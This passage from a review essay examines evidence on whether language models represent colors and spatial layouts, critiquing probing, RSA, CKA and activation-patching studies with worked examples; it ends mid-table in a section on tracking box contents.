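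*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2023) reports ratings from 426 people with typical color vision, who judged how different the two colors in each pair looked on a scale from 0 to 7. Across all pairs of 93 colors, the rank correlation between the average ratings and CIEDE2000 distances was 0.71. CIELAB is an imperfect model of typical vision, so a language model that agreed perfectly with these people would score only 0.71 against CIEDE2000 distances. Average ratings from another 257 people, who had red-green color blindness, had a correlation of no more than 0.67 with the first group's.

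Similarity may not even behave like distance. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that people's similarity judgments break the rules of distance, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes. For instance, distance is the same in both directions, but someone may find pink more like red than red is like pink.

### Turning a word into a point

"Green" covers a whole region of color space, so researchers have to choose a point to represent it. Abdou and colleagues used a survey in which 51 Americans named each of the 330 chips with a single word of their choice. Of the 122 words the participants used, the researchers kept the 18 that occurred at least 100 times, including "red," "blue," "turquoise" and "maroon." They placed each word at the average position of the chips that people had given that name, weighted by how many people had used it for each chip. If only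 two chips were called "pink," one by 40 people and the other by 10, the point for "pink" would be a fifth of the way from the first chip to the second.

The average discards the size and shape of the region. "Green" covers far more chips than "yellow," and people disagree about chips near a boundary. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) therefore uses 86 overlapping categories, fitted to a survey of 2,496 people, as its reference, so a color can belong partly to "red" and partly to "dark red."

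They tested eleven image models, which receive the colors themselves, unlike text-only models. For each model, they compared the similarities between the 330 chips with those in the new reference, then statistically removed whatever CIELAB distance could explain. The remaining rank correlation was about 0.46 for the two models trained to reconstruct missing parts of images, and between −0.03 and 0.28 for the other nine. So even a model that processes images may match people's categories little better than CIELAB distance predicts.

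### Comparing distances without fitting a map

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, compares two spaces without a probe. The researcher computes the distance between every pair of items in each space, then measures how well the two sets of distances agree. Here are the three web colors again, with invented distances for a model:

| Pair | Distance in CIELAB | Distance in the model |
|---|---|---|
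| Red and orange | 61 | 0.2 |
| Red and blue | 176 | 0.5 |
| Orange and blue | 199 | 0.4 |

The model correctly ranks red and orange as the closest pair but reverses the order of the other two pairs. Of the three comparisons between rows, two agree and one disagrees, so Kendall's τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Spearman's rank correlation for the same table is 0.5.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, also uses the sizes of the distances. In the version that Loyola and colleagues use, a distance d becomes a similarity between 0 and 1:

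K = exp( −d² / 2σ² )

Here σ is the median distance in that space, which removes the difference in units. The researcher then centers each table of similarities, so that every row and column adds up to zero. The score is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the overall sizes of the two tables:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( ΣKᵢⱼ² · ΣLᵢⱼ² )

For the three colors, CKA is 0.95, so the same arrangement can score 0.33, 0.5 or 0.95 depending on the measure. The 0.95 is less impressive than it looks, because a model that put all three colors equally far apart would still get a CKA of 0.77. This baseline falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of colors, so CKA scores from samples of very different sizes aren't comparable.

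RSA and CKA scores are not directly comparable to a probe's R². Suppose a model's activations for color words vary mostly with word length. A probe can ignore that direction and predict the color from the others. RSA and CKA count every direction, so "turquoise" and "lavender" would look similar because both words are long. A representation can therefore get a low similarity score even when a probe recovers the colors accurately.

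### Eighteen color words

Abdou and colleagues tested three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, and compared them with fastText and with co-occurrence statistics for words within three places of each other. For each color word, they averaged the language model's activations over sentences sampled from the web. The last column gives a linear probe's selectivity, which is its R² on the true colors minus its R² on shuffled colors.

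| Representation | Kendall's τ, best layer | Kendall's τ, average over layers | Probe selectivity, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| ELECTRA | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| RoBERTa | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| fastText | 0.23 | – | 0.72 |
| Co-occurrence statistics | 0.17 | – | 0.71 |

A τ of 0.26 means that about 63% of comparisons between distances come out in the right order, against 62% for fastText. The difference is tiny, and each language model is scored once per layer, which gives it more chances at a high score than fastText, which is scored only once. BERT's average over its layers is below fastText's score. RoBERTa reached 0.33 in one layer when it read each color word without a sentence, but its average in that test was only 0.02. The correlations disappeared when the researchers shuffled the words' positions in color space, so the models do contain some color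 structure, but on this evidence they contain about as much as a good static embedding.

The structures also matched only coarsely. In both CIELAB and BERT, the nearest words to "violet" included "purple," "lavender" and "pink," and the farthest included "olive" and "black," but the order within such clusters didn't consistently match. Warm colors generally matched better than cool ones. Color words matched worse if they often occur in set phrases and better if they are often used as adjectives. This makes sense if the color structure comes from descriptions of how things look, since phrases such as "green card" don't describe appearance.

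The probes' selectivity looks much more impressive, rising to 0.76 for BERT and 0.78 for ELECTRA with template sentences such as "the skirt is red." But these probes predicted the colors of chips, and each chip's vector was an average of the vectors for the words people had used to name it. If half the participants called a chip "blue" and half "green," its vector was halfway between the vectors for those two words.

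With only 18 word vectors and about a thousand weights per coordinate, a probe can assign any color to any word. From the training chips, it can learn which region of color space goes with "green" and then place new chips by their names. It could do much the same with 18 random vectors. The control task doesn't rule this out, because shuffling the chips' colors scatters chips with the same name across color space, and no set of word vectors could then predict them well. Most of the selectivity probably comes from the names that 51 people gave the chips, which would explain why even co-occurrence statistics reach 0.71. As with country labels, much of the structure the probe recovers is already in the data used to fit it.

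### From "bright red" to "garden's darkest night"

People often use longer descriptions of colors than "red." In *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (2023), Loyola and the same two colleagues tested 953,522 names from a website where users invent names for colors. The match with color space was generally low for BERT, RoBERTa and a third model, T5, and it fell as the names became more subjective. FastText was again a strong baseline. Surprisingly, BERT's probe scored only slightly higher on names that contained a color word (0.401) than on names that didn't (0.381).

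The researchers also gave the models a few examples and asked them to complete comparisons such as "rotten meat red is darker than ripe red pepper." The models did well, even on subjective color names. They could evidently use some relations between colors that the fitted maps didn't capture, although some answers may have been easy to guess because phrases such as "darker than" are common.

Their October 2026 study covers newer models, though all predate 2025. It uses five text models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, and PaliGemma2, which also processes images. The three datasets are 8,521 mostly plain descriptions in ten languages, 21,364 more figurative names in six languages, and 122 Munsell chips. The researchers averaged the activations over each description's tokens and computed CKA between these averages and CIELAB at every layer.

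On the two larger datasets, CKA peaked in the early layers and fell by about 80% by the last layer. Scores for the Munsell chips were higher, but the number of colors affects CKA, so the researchers drew five samples of 122 colors from the plain English descriptions. The table shows the averages.

| Model | Highest CKA | CKA in last layer | Layer with highest CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.26 | 0.09 | 1 |
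| Gemma-2-9B | 0.25 | 0.17 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0 |

Loyola and colleagues conclude that models have a "perceptual window" in their early-to-middle layers, which closes as later layers prepare the next-word prediction. The table doesn't support this for most of the models. Layer 0 contains the token vectors before any processing, so averaging them gives a static word embedding. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, no later layer matched color space better than this embedding. For places, by contrast, Llama-2-7B's layers did considerably better than its token vectors.

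CKA peaked between 0.31 and 0.41 for English descriptions containing one of the eleven basic color terms, such as "bright red," but only between 0.07 and 0.10 for those without one, such as "dull teal." The researchers take this as evidence that perceptual structure emerges mainly when a description names a standard color category.

Shared words in the color descriptions may be a simpler explanation for these scores. "Bright red" and "dark red" share a token, so their averaged vectors are similar, as are their colors. A model with an unrelated vector for each color word would therefore match CIELAB to some extent, even if its vector for orange were no closer to red than its vector for blue. Loyola and colleagues don't compare their scores (0.31 to 0.41) with a measure of how many words the descriptions share, so it is unclear how much of the match reflects relations between different colors.

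They also argue that the match with color space predicts how useful a layer is. They trained probes on six tasks, such as separating warm colors from cool ones. A probe on Mistral's layer 6 activations reached 96.7% accuracy on that task, and they describe layer 6 as the layer where Mistral's match with CIELAB peaks. But the match peaked at layer 0 in both the samples of 122 and a separate test on up to 1,000 descriptions. The probe also may not need color geometry for this task, since 62% of the English descriptions contain a basic color term and it could learn which terms are warm.

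For one model and dataset, the correlation between CKA and accuracy across layers was 0.70. The researchers computed 120 such correlations using four measures of similarity, and only 15 (12.5%) were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5% threshold. There may be a real relation, but it is much weaker than the highlighted 0.70 suggests.

The fall in CKA toward the last layer also has more than one possible explanation. CKA was lowest in layers where a few directions accounted for most of the variation. If those directions encode the next word, the distances between descriptions will mostly reflect the next word, even though color information may remain in directions that vary less. Accuracy on the six tasks fell in later layers, so some information probably becomes harder to read, but the drop in CKA alone doesn't measure how much.

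The researchers used the same score that compares a model with CIELAB to compare descriptions of matching colors in pairs of languages, such as English and French. The average across language pairs was between 0.56 and 0.71 at layer 0, depending on the model, and between 0.29 and 0.56 in the last layer. The languages therefore match one another considerably more closely than any of them matches CIELAB. Loyola and colleagues attribute this to shared habits in how people talk about colors. Words that languages have in common, such as "navy" in the Portuguese data, could also contribute.

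### What models answer when asked

Researchers can also ask a model directly how similar two colors are. Its answers show what it can work out about the colors, but not how it represents them.

Kawakita and colleagues asked the early 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the difference between pairs of colors from 0 to 7, using the same 93 colors that people had rated. They wrote each color as a hex code, the six-character code that web pages use. They compared the models' ratings with those from people with typical color vision, first by ordinary RSA and then by a method that does not use the color labels.

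| Compared with typical ratings | Rank correlation | Colors matched without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB (amounts of red, green and blue light) | 0.60 | 5.4% |

The last column comes from Gromov-Wasserstein alignment, which tries to match the items in two spaces by their distances alone. It searches for the assignment Γ that minimizes

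Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² · Γᵢₖ · Γⱼₗ

where Dᵢⱼ is the difference between colors i and j in people's ratings and D′ₖₗ is the difference between colors k and l in the model's. Γᵢₖ is the degree to which color i in the first space corresponds to color k in the second. The labels come back only at the end, to count how many colors the method matched with themselves. Guessing would match about one in 93.

In the earlier table of three colors, this method would match blue correctly but confuse red with orange, because red is farther from blue than orange is in the invented model, the reverse of their order in CIELAB. This single reversal mismatches two of the three colors but leaves CKA at 0.95.

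GPT-4 matched 85 of the 93 colors, which requires reproducing fine distinctions as well as broad categories. The low figure for CIELAB is harder to interpret because colors lie roughly around a circle. A slight distortion could make the distances fit best with the whole circle turned or flipped, which would mismatch almost every color. Even the two groups of people matched on only 7.5% of colors. A high percentage is good evidence of close agreement, but a low one doesn't mean that two spaces have little in common.

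Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of colors and five other types of stimulus. The best model's correlation with people's judgments was 0.92 for musical pitch, 0.89 for both loudness and color, 0.57 for spoken consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the timbre of instruments. When the researchers placed colors that GPT-4 had rated as similar close together, the colors formed the color wheel.

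The color test was easier than Kawakita and colleagues'. It used 14 spectral colors, which differ mainly in hue, and each prompt included three of the human ratings as examples. The color ratings had also been published decades earlier, so the models may have seen them. But the models hadn't trained on the pitch and consonant ratings, which the researchers collected themselves. On these, GPT-4 agreed with the average human ratings at least as well as two halves of the human group agreed with each other, so recall of published ratings can't explain all the results.

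GPT-4's training on images doesn't seem to be the main reason for its success with color. Its correlation for color was 0.15 higher than the average of the other two models, and the gain was almost the same for pitch, taste and consonants. Marjieh and colleagues attribute the improvement to more or better text. Kawakita and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4 given color patches matched people slightly less well than the version given hex codes.

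### Reciting color codes

A hex code is itself a measurement of the red, green and blue light in a color, each on a scale from 00 to FF. In #FFA500, the code for orange, red is FF, green is A5 and blue is 00. A model could compare two colors by doing arithmetic on these digits. It could also have memorized a published table that converts hex codes to names or CIELAB coordinates.

Kawakita and colleagues included RGB and CIELAB to test whether the models were just calculating with color codes. Distances between RGB values predict people's similarity ratings about as well as GPT-3.5 does, so GPT-3.5 may be doing little more than comparing digits. GPT-4 agrees with people better than either RGB or CIELAB distances do, and far better in the unlabeled test, so calculating with the codes isn't enough to explain its answers. GPT-4 is also unlikely to have memorized the ratings, which appeared in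 a 2023 preprint.

Another possibility is that models learn hex codes much as they learn words. Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss (2024), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color-Concept Associations*, point out that a web page's code contains hex codes close to the text readers see. A page about carrots is likely to contain codes for orange. The researchers gave 71 hex codes to GPT-4 and asked how strongly each color was associated with each of 70 concepts, from "banana" to "justice."

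GPT-4's answers had an average correlation of 0.67 with people's ratings, ranging from 0.08 to 0.93 depending on the concept. Ratings from two halves of the human group correlated at 0.93 on average. GPT-4 is clearly less reliable than people here, but its answers go well beyond what a table of color names contains.

Marjieh and colleagues also found that GPT-4 groups the same color codes differently depending on the language of the question. Russian has separate basic words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*), and GPT-4 used both when asked in Russian. It chose *siniy* for 18 of the 330 Munsell colors and *goluboy* for 33, while the most common choice among Russian speakers was *siniy* for 29 and *goluboy* for 26. A single memorized table would not produce different boundaries in different languages, though the model could have learned a separate set of names for each language.

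These results show that GPT-4's training text contains detailed information about how colors look to people, but that information could come from color measurements in the text rather than from ordinary words. A cleaner test would be to train a model on text without color codes and then ask it about color words.

Some newer models also have default colors. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026), researchers had models play a game of matching colors to words. Many of the models tended to choose blue for meaningless words. The researchers conclude that mistakes on real words often reflect this default rather than a wrong association. The default also makes a correct answer of blue for "sky" weaker evidence of a learned association than a correct answer of orange for "carrot."

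### What people who have never seen color know

People blind from birth are the closest human comparison for a model that has only read about color. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many of them know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colors form a circle. They can also reason about why an object has its color. Since they can't have learned this by looking, language must be able to convey the basic arrangement of colors.

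Some of what language models learn about color may come from explicit statements, such as "orange is between red and yellow," and some from patterns in how people use color words. *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence* (van Paridon and Lupyan) argues that people can learn what others mean by a word from the contexts in which it appears, even without observing what it refers to. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) discusses associations such as red with "hot" and blue with "cold," which many people blind from birth share. In *Statistical or embodied* (2026), an AIhub interview about color metaphors, Douglas Guilbeault similarly expects language models to learn a link as common as the one between anger and red.

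Blind people's knowledge is less complete for particular objects. Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, describe an earlier experiment in which most blind participants could name the colors of fruits and vegetables but a few could not. The participants didn't use color when they sorted the same foods into groups. According to a report in The Psychologist, a British magazine, blind and sighted people gave largely similar explanations of why objects have the colors they do, but differed more in associations such as bananas with yellow.

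Blind people are an imperfect comparison for language models. They can ask questions, and they learn about objects through touch, taste and smell. Language models are trained on far more text than any person reads, including hex codes and books on color science. Still, blind people can learn the order of colors without seeing them, so a model's correct ordering isn't evidence of anything like vision.

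The order of colors also contains much less information than the distances between them. Someone can know that orange lies between red and yellow without knowing which it looks closer to, and a rank correlation of 0.26 doesn't even require the order to be right in every case. Vision seems to give sighted people a separate source of knowledge about color. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* cites a review of brain-imaging studies that found a representation of color derived from language in both blind and sighted people, and a second representation derived from the senses only in people who had seen colors.

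## Do models build a layout from a description of a space?

Training text is full of statements about cities and colors, so a model could have memorized how they are arranged. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a space. If a prompt puts a library east of a museum in a town that doesn't exist, the model can't have memorized the layout, so anything it represents about the layout must come from the prompt. The researcher also knows the true layout exactly and can rotate, mirror or enlarge it, then check whether the model's representation changes to match.

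The drawback is that a description usually contains much less information than a map.

### One description, many maps

Suppose a prompt reads, "The lamp is east of the desk. The chair is east of the lamp." These sentences fix the order of the three objects from west to east but not the distances between them. If the desk is at 0, the lamp and the chair could be at 1 and 2, at 1 and 10, or at 9 and 10.

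A probe needs specific numbers to predict, so the researcher must choose one reference map. Suppose a model represents the objects at positions 0, 9 and 10. The table shows R² for the best straight-line fit from these positions to each reference map.

| Desk | Lamp | Chair | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 9 | 10 | 1.00 |

The model's score depends heavily on the researcher's choice, even though the model has made no mistake. Some descriptions don't even fix the order of the objects. If the lamp and the chair are both east of the desk, either could be farther east.

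*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) places each object exactly one unit from the object that the text relates it to. In one example prompt, B is left of A, C is behind B, D is behind C, and E is right of D. The model has to choose where E is relative to A from four options. With one-unit steps, the moves left and right cancel out, so E is directly behind A. But the prompt doesn't mention distances. If the step left is longer than the step right, E is behind A and to the left, and if it is shorter, E is behind A and to the right. All three answers are among the options, but only "directly behind" counts as correct.

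Another approach is to count the possibilities. In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models explore invented rooms on a grid. In the text version, a model might learn that a chair is to the front left and "near," which means up to two grid units away. The researchers counted the positions that each object could still have, given everything the model had observed, and calculated

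E = 1 − Σ log₂ Cᵢ / (N · log₂ M)

where N is the number of objects, M is the number of positions an object could have at the start, and Cᵢ is the number still possible for object i. If a single object could be in 64 places at first and in 8 after some exploring, E is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. Zhang and colleagues use this to measure how efficiently models explore, and they ask the models to write out their maps instead of probing activations. The same count could tell a researcher which predicted positions deserve full credit.

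### Rotated and scrambled worlds

*Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2021) was an early study that used invented worlds. Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-2 and GPT-3 a few small grids written as text, each with a word for the position of a marked cell, such as "left." They then tested the models on related words that hadn't appeared in the examples, such as "right."

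Some tests rotated the whole world, so that "north" might mean the right-hand side of the grid. Rotation preserves the relations between the directions, so a model that represents them can infer that "east" is now at the bottom. Other tests scrambled the words, so that the position of "north" gave no clue to the position of "east." The largest GPT-3 model could carry the relations over to rotated worlds but not to scrambled ones. It was evidently using the relations between directions, not just recalling each word's usual position. The smaller models struggled with the task. Matching a word to one marked cell, as this task required, is much simpler than assembling a layout of several objects.

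Habits of ordinary language use can still lead models to wrong answers about a layout. Jiang, Qin and Li (2026), in *SpatialText*, gave several models written descriptions of rooms in photographs and asked questions about them. One type of question concerns a person lying on their back with their head toward the north. Their left side is to the east, as it would be for someone who faces south and then falls backward. The models often paired "left" with "west" instead, which would be right for someone standing and facing north. Jiang and colleagues also describe a tendency to assume that beds face north, whatever the text says.

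The study concludes that the models rely on which words often occur together rather than on a map of the room. This is plausible, but a model could also make the first mistake by forming a correct map and then reading "left" as the left side of the page. The study examines only the models' answers and doesn't report how often either error occurs, so its results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

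DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model tested, correctly answered 50 of 56 questions about where things are when the description used fixed directions such as north, but only 12 of 28 when the description used the viewpoint of an observer or an object. The much smaller Qwen3-8B had the same scores. Some of the viewpoint questions may be ambiguous, since "to the left of the bed" can mean the viewer's left or the left of someone lying in it.

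Jiang and colleagues also argue that complete descriptions often confuse models more than incomplete ones, which would suggest that the models can handle single relations but not a whole layout. Their data are mixed. They tested seven smaller models on computer-generated scenes in two and three dimensions, and accuracy was higher with the complete description in 8 of the 14 comparisons.

### Relation words or positions?

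A wrong answer can come from a faulty map or from having no map, so other researchers have looked at models' activations. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) defines a spatial world model as a set of object positions in three-dimensional space. In such a model, "above," "left" and "in front" should correspond to perpendicular directions, and "below" should point in the opposite direction from "above."

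The researchers tested Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from 2024, on sentences that combined 61 object names with six relations, such as "The cup is above the table." They took the activation at the last token before the period and held out a tenth of the objects for testing. A linear probe identified the relation with an accuracy of 1.00 at each of the three layers they examined.

Tehenan and colleagues annotated their prompts with object positions but reported accuracies for relation labels. The relation is a word in the sentence, so a program that searched for "above" would do just as well. A better test would use sentences that differ in wording but describe the same layout, such as "The cup is above the table" and "The table is below the cup." A probe that recovers positions should place the cup above the table in both, while a probe that detects relation words would give them different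 labels.

The study's main argument is geometric. The researchers averaged the activations for a diagonal relation, such as "above and right," and compared the result with the sum of the averages for "above" and "right." They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They also checked whether opposite relations have opposite directions. They made each comparison with the full activations of 3,072 entries and again after projecting them onto two or three principal components. The table shows the results for layer 24.

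| Comparison | Full activations | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal relations and the sums of their parts (average) | 0.395 | 0.993 |
| "Above" and the reverse of "below" | 0.447 | 0.978 |
| "Left" and the reverse of "right" | 0.964 | 0.997 |
| "In front" and the reverse of "behind" | 0.113 | 0.995 |

In the full activations, only "left" and "right" are close to opposite. "In front" and "behind" are nearly perpendicular, but the projection makes them almost exactly opposite.

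The projection can create this agreement by itself. With only a few vectors, the principal components are largely the differences between those vectors. Take any two vectors u and v of length 1 whose dot product is c. Their positions along the difference u − v are

u · (u − v) = 1 − c

v · (u − v) = c − 1

These are exact opposites for any c below 1, so directions for "cup" and "Tuesday" would also become opposites. Something similar happens with two pairs. Suppose "above" and "below" are 91 degrees apart, "left" and "right" are too, and the pairs are otherwise unrelated. The first two principal components are then the difference between "above" and "below" and the difference between "left" and "right." After projection, the words in each pair are exactly opposite and the two pairs are perpendicular, which the researchers took as a sign of spatial structure.

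The agreement for diagonal relations isn't guaranteed in this way, because a projected average could point anywhere in the plane. But a sentence with the relation "above and right" contains both words. If the activation carries some information about each word, its projection will be close to the sum of the directions for "above" and "right", whether or not the model represents any space. In the full activations, the diagonal direction has a similarity of 0.395 with this sum. That is far above chance, since random directions with this many entries typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, but it means the sum accounts for only about 16% of the diagonal direction's squared length.

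Tehenan and colleagues also intervened by adding a multiple of a relation's direction to the activations:

h′ = h + α · v

They counted the intervention as successful if the model's output contained the word for the target relation, and interpreted the results as evidence that the model uses these directions. However, adding a direction that distinguishes sentences containing "below" could make the word "below" more likely without changing where the model represents any object. A third object would make the test stricter. If the prompt also put a lamp level with the table, moving the cup below the table should make the model answer that the cup is below the lamp.

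### How much does counting explain?

An and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, both from 2024, on longer descriptions, in which the answer depends on combining several facts. The descriptions contained 3 to 10 facts and were written in English, Chinese and Arabic. They trained linear probes to predict the position of the last object relative to the first. In English, R² peaked in the middle or later layers, at 0.37 for the instruction-tuned Qwen model and 0.38 for Llama, and fell sharply toward the final layers. In Chinese and Arabic, it peaked between 0.24 and 0.27.

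A predictor that ignores the objects altogether can do at least as well. Suppose it just subtracts the number of times "left" occurs from the number of times "right" occurs. In the researchers' published recipe, each new object gets a random earlier object as its neighbor, so only some of the facts lie on the chain that connects the first object to the last. Facts on the chain affect both the count and the true position. The others affect only the count. The predictor's R² is therefore

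R² = average number of facts on the chain / average number of facts

With 3 to 10 facts, these averages are about 2.8 and 6.5, so R² is about 0.42. The probes could have reached their scores by detecting which relation words the text contained. An and colleagues don't compare their probes with such a count, so their results are not good evidence that the models combined the facts into a layout.

The models' answers don't match the probe scores well either. Qwen answered 49% of the English questions correctly, and Llama only 4%, although Llama's R² was slightly higher. Since guessing among four options would give 25%, Llama's score probably comes from a problem with the answer format.

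The study also included two tasks in which the text describes changes. The first was to track which way someone faces after a series of turns, and the second was to find a point's final position after a series of moves and other operations. For Qwen in English, R² was about 0 on the first task and 0.40 on the second. In the second task, the researchers also replaced activations with those from a prompt that differed in one operation. The model's answers shifted toward the changed path, most strongly when the replaced activations were in layers 14 to 18. However, the replacement copied everything in those activations, not just the position.

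An and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to find features related to space. Removing the most important ones reduced accuracy by 14.5% for final positions and by 29% for facing directions, but the 29% drop means little because accuracy on facing directions was already close to guessing. Only 12% to 18% of the features were shared between tasks, which they interpret as a sign that the models have no single system for space. However, they seem to have trained a separate autoencoder for each task, and two autoencoders can learn different features even from the same data. It would be useful to compare this overlap with the overlap between two autoencoders trained on the same task.

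### Reading a map from a grid

A grid drawn in text fixes every position, so no distances are missing. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B guide an agent to a goal through grids of 7×7 to 15×15 cells. The prompt showed the whole grid, with one token per cell.

Rotating, reflecting or transposing the grids made no statistically significant difference to the model's performance, but enlarging them did. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest.

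The researchers then tried to reconstruct the grid from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. They gave a probe one activation and the coordinates of one cell, and the probe classified the cell as agent, goal, wall, open floor or outside the grid. On 11×11 grids, a linear probe was right 39.1% of the time and a small neural network 75.7%. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly.

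The design gave the linear probe little chance, however. Its score for each label has the form

score = w · a + u·x + v·y + b

where a is the activation, x and y are the cell's coordinates, and w, u, v and b are fixed weights. The activation is the same for every cell in a grid, so it raises or lowers a label's score for all of them equally. As a result, the cells where "agent" scores higher than "open floor" all lie on one side of a straight line, and the line has the same slope in every grid. The probe can't pick out one cell surrounded by open floor, even if the activation contains the agent's exact coordinates in linear form.

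To find the agent, a probe has to compare the cell's coordinates with the agent's, for instance by computing

(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)²

where x₀ and y₀ are the agent's coordinates. This involves multiplying x by x₀, which a weighted sum can't do but a neural network can approximate. The network may therefore owe much of its advantage to a calculation it performs itself. It may also learn where walls tend to be in the training grids. A fairer linear probe would predict the agent's row and column directly from the activation, or use separate weights for each cell.

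The neural probe labeled several neighboring cells as the agent or the goal, though its best guess was on average less than two steps from the right cell, even on the largest grids. It was less reliable for walls. The probe's accuracy fell from about 75% to 60% after the model had finished reasoning.

Arghal and colleagues asked whether the blurry maps could explain the model's bad moves. Of the moves that were not optimal on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were optimal on the reconstructed grid. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because two of the four possible moves are often optimal on open ground.

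The researchers' preliminary interventions give little evidence that the model uses the map where the probes found it. They replaced the model's activations with those from a grid with the agent or the goal in a different place. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the end-of-prompt tokens that the probes had read, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, either at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the move.

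### Links instead of coordinates

Qin and colleagues found that models store relations mainly as pairwise links. They tested 11 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on 14 types of relation, including three spatial ones: east and west, north and south, and ahead and behind. For example, they might tell a model that a library is east of a museum and the museum is east of a station, then ask whether the station is west of the library. Models with more than about 10 billion parameters could usually infer such unstated relations, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so the ability doesn't depend on associations between familiar places.

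To find out what the models stored, the researchers moved activations from one prompt into another. For example, a second prompt might say that a school is east of a park and the park is east of a bank. The researchers replaced the activations for "museum" in the first prompt with those for the first mention of "park" in the second, in every layer. If these activations recorded that the park is west of the school, the model should still place it there. Instead, the models gave the park the museum's position, west of the library and east of the station. This pattern held for every type of relation, provided the model could do the task in the first place.

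The activation for a name therefore seems to contain the name and its role in the whole structure. Qin and colleagues propose that the two simply add up:

a(name, role) ≈ φ(name) + φ(role)

If so, subtracting the activation for a name in one role from its activation in another leaves only the change of role. Adding this difference to one name and subtracting it from another should then swap their roles. This worked for most types of relation. The exceptions were all in tasks about order, apparently including the three spatial ones. The researchers suspect that tokens after the names still contained copies of the original roles.

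A family tree illustrates their test for coordinates. One prompt says that Alice has a daughter, Beth, and that Beth has a daughter, Carol. A second prompt differs only in making Beth the mother of Alice. The researchers ran the first prompt but replaced the activations for the end of the text (the second "has daughter" through "Carol") with those from the second prompt. If the model had worked out Carol's place in the whole tree while reading, it should now treat her as Alice's sister. If it had stored only the link between Beth and Carol and combined links when answering, it should still treat her as Alice's granddaughter.

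The models generally answered as if Carol were the granddaughter, which supports the idea of separate links. But when the researchers swapped the roles of the two prompts, some of Gemma 3 27B's answers followed the prompt that had supplied the copied activations. This suggests that the model also computes some information about the whole tree in advance.

The test is less decisive for spatial relations. Reversing the first fact puts the library west of the museum and the museum east of the station, which doesn't determine whether the library is east or west of the station. The correct answer is then "Unknown," and Qin and colleagues report that models don't reliably give it. A model that stored coordinates could therefore fail the test just because it didn't answer "Unknown" when it should have.

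Qin and colleagues also traced how a model looks up names. In a transformer, each token provides keys, which later tokens use to find it, and values, which contain the information they retrieve. To answer who Beth's mother is, a model would first use Beth's name to find her role, then use the mother's role to find a name. If so, names should matter in the keys of earlier layers and the values of later ones. The researchers tested this by replacing keys and values with averages over 100 prompts with other names. The models could still answer when information about names remained only in those two places, but not when it remained only in the earlier values and the later keys. In Gemma 3 27B, about 200 keys and values, roughly 1% of the total, were enough.

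The researchers edited the values stored with Alice's name, which made the model answer that Beth's mother was Daisy, a name from another prompt. The model still answered that Alice's daughter was Beth. These answers contradict each other, which could not happen if the model read both from a single map, because moving a point on a map changes both its relation to the other points and theirs to it.

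A model that stores layouts as links could record every fact in a description and answer questions correctly, yet score close to zero on a probe for coordinates. Links also avoid the problem of the lamp, the desk and the chair, because they don't require distances that the text never gave. It would be better to score such a model against the relations that the description implies, along with those it leaves open. But Qin and colleagues' prompts contained only three items, so combining links took a single step. With twenty objects it could take many steps, and working out positions in advance might become more useful.

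## Can a model's record of changing states be checked step by step?

A description of a room gives one arrangement, and often only part of it. But if a text states where everything starts and what happens next, the correct state after every sentence follows exactly:

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here sₜ is the state after sentence t, xₜ is that sentence, and f is the update rule. This is the closest ordinary language comes to the example of the orbiting planets, although f comes from the meanings of words such as "put" and "remove" rather than from the laws of physics.

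Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, use short texts about seven boxes. In one of them, three operations change the contents of the first three boxes, and the other four boxes stay as they were:

| Sentence | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | apple | peach | clock, jar |
| Put the watch into Box 1. | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar |
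| Remove the jar from Box 2. | apple | peach, watch | clock |
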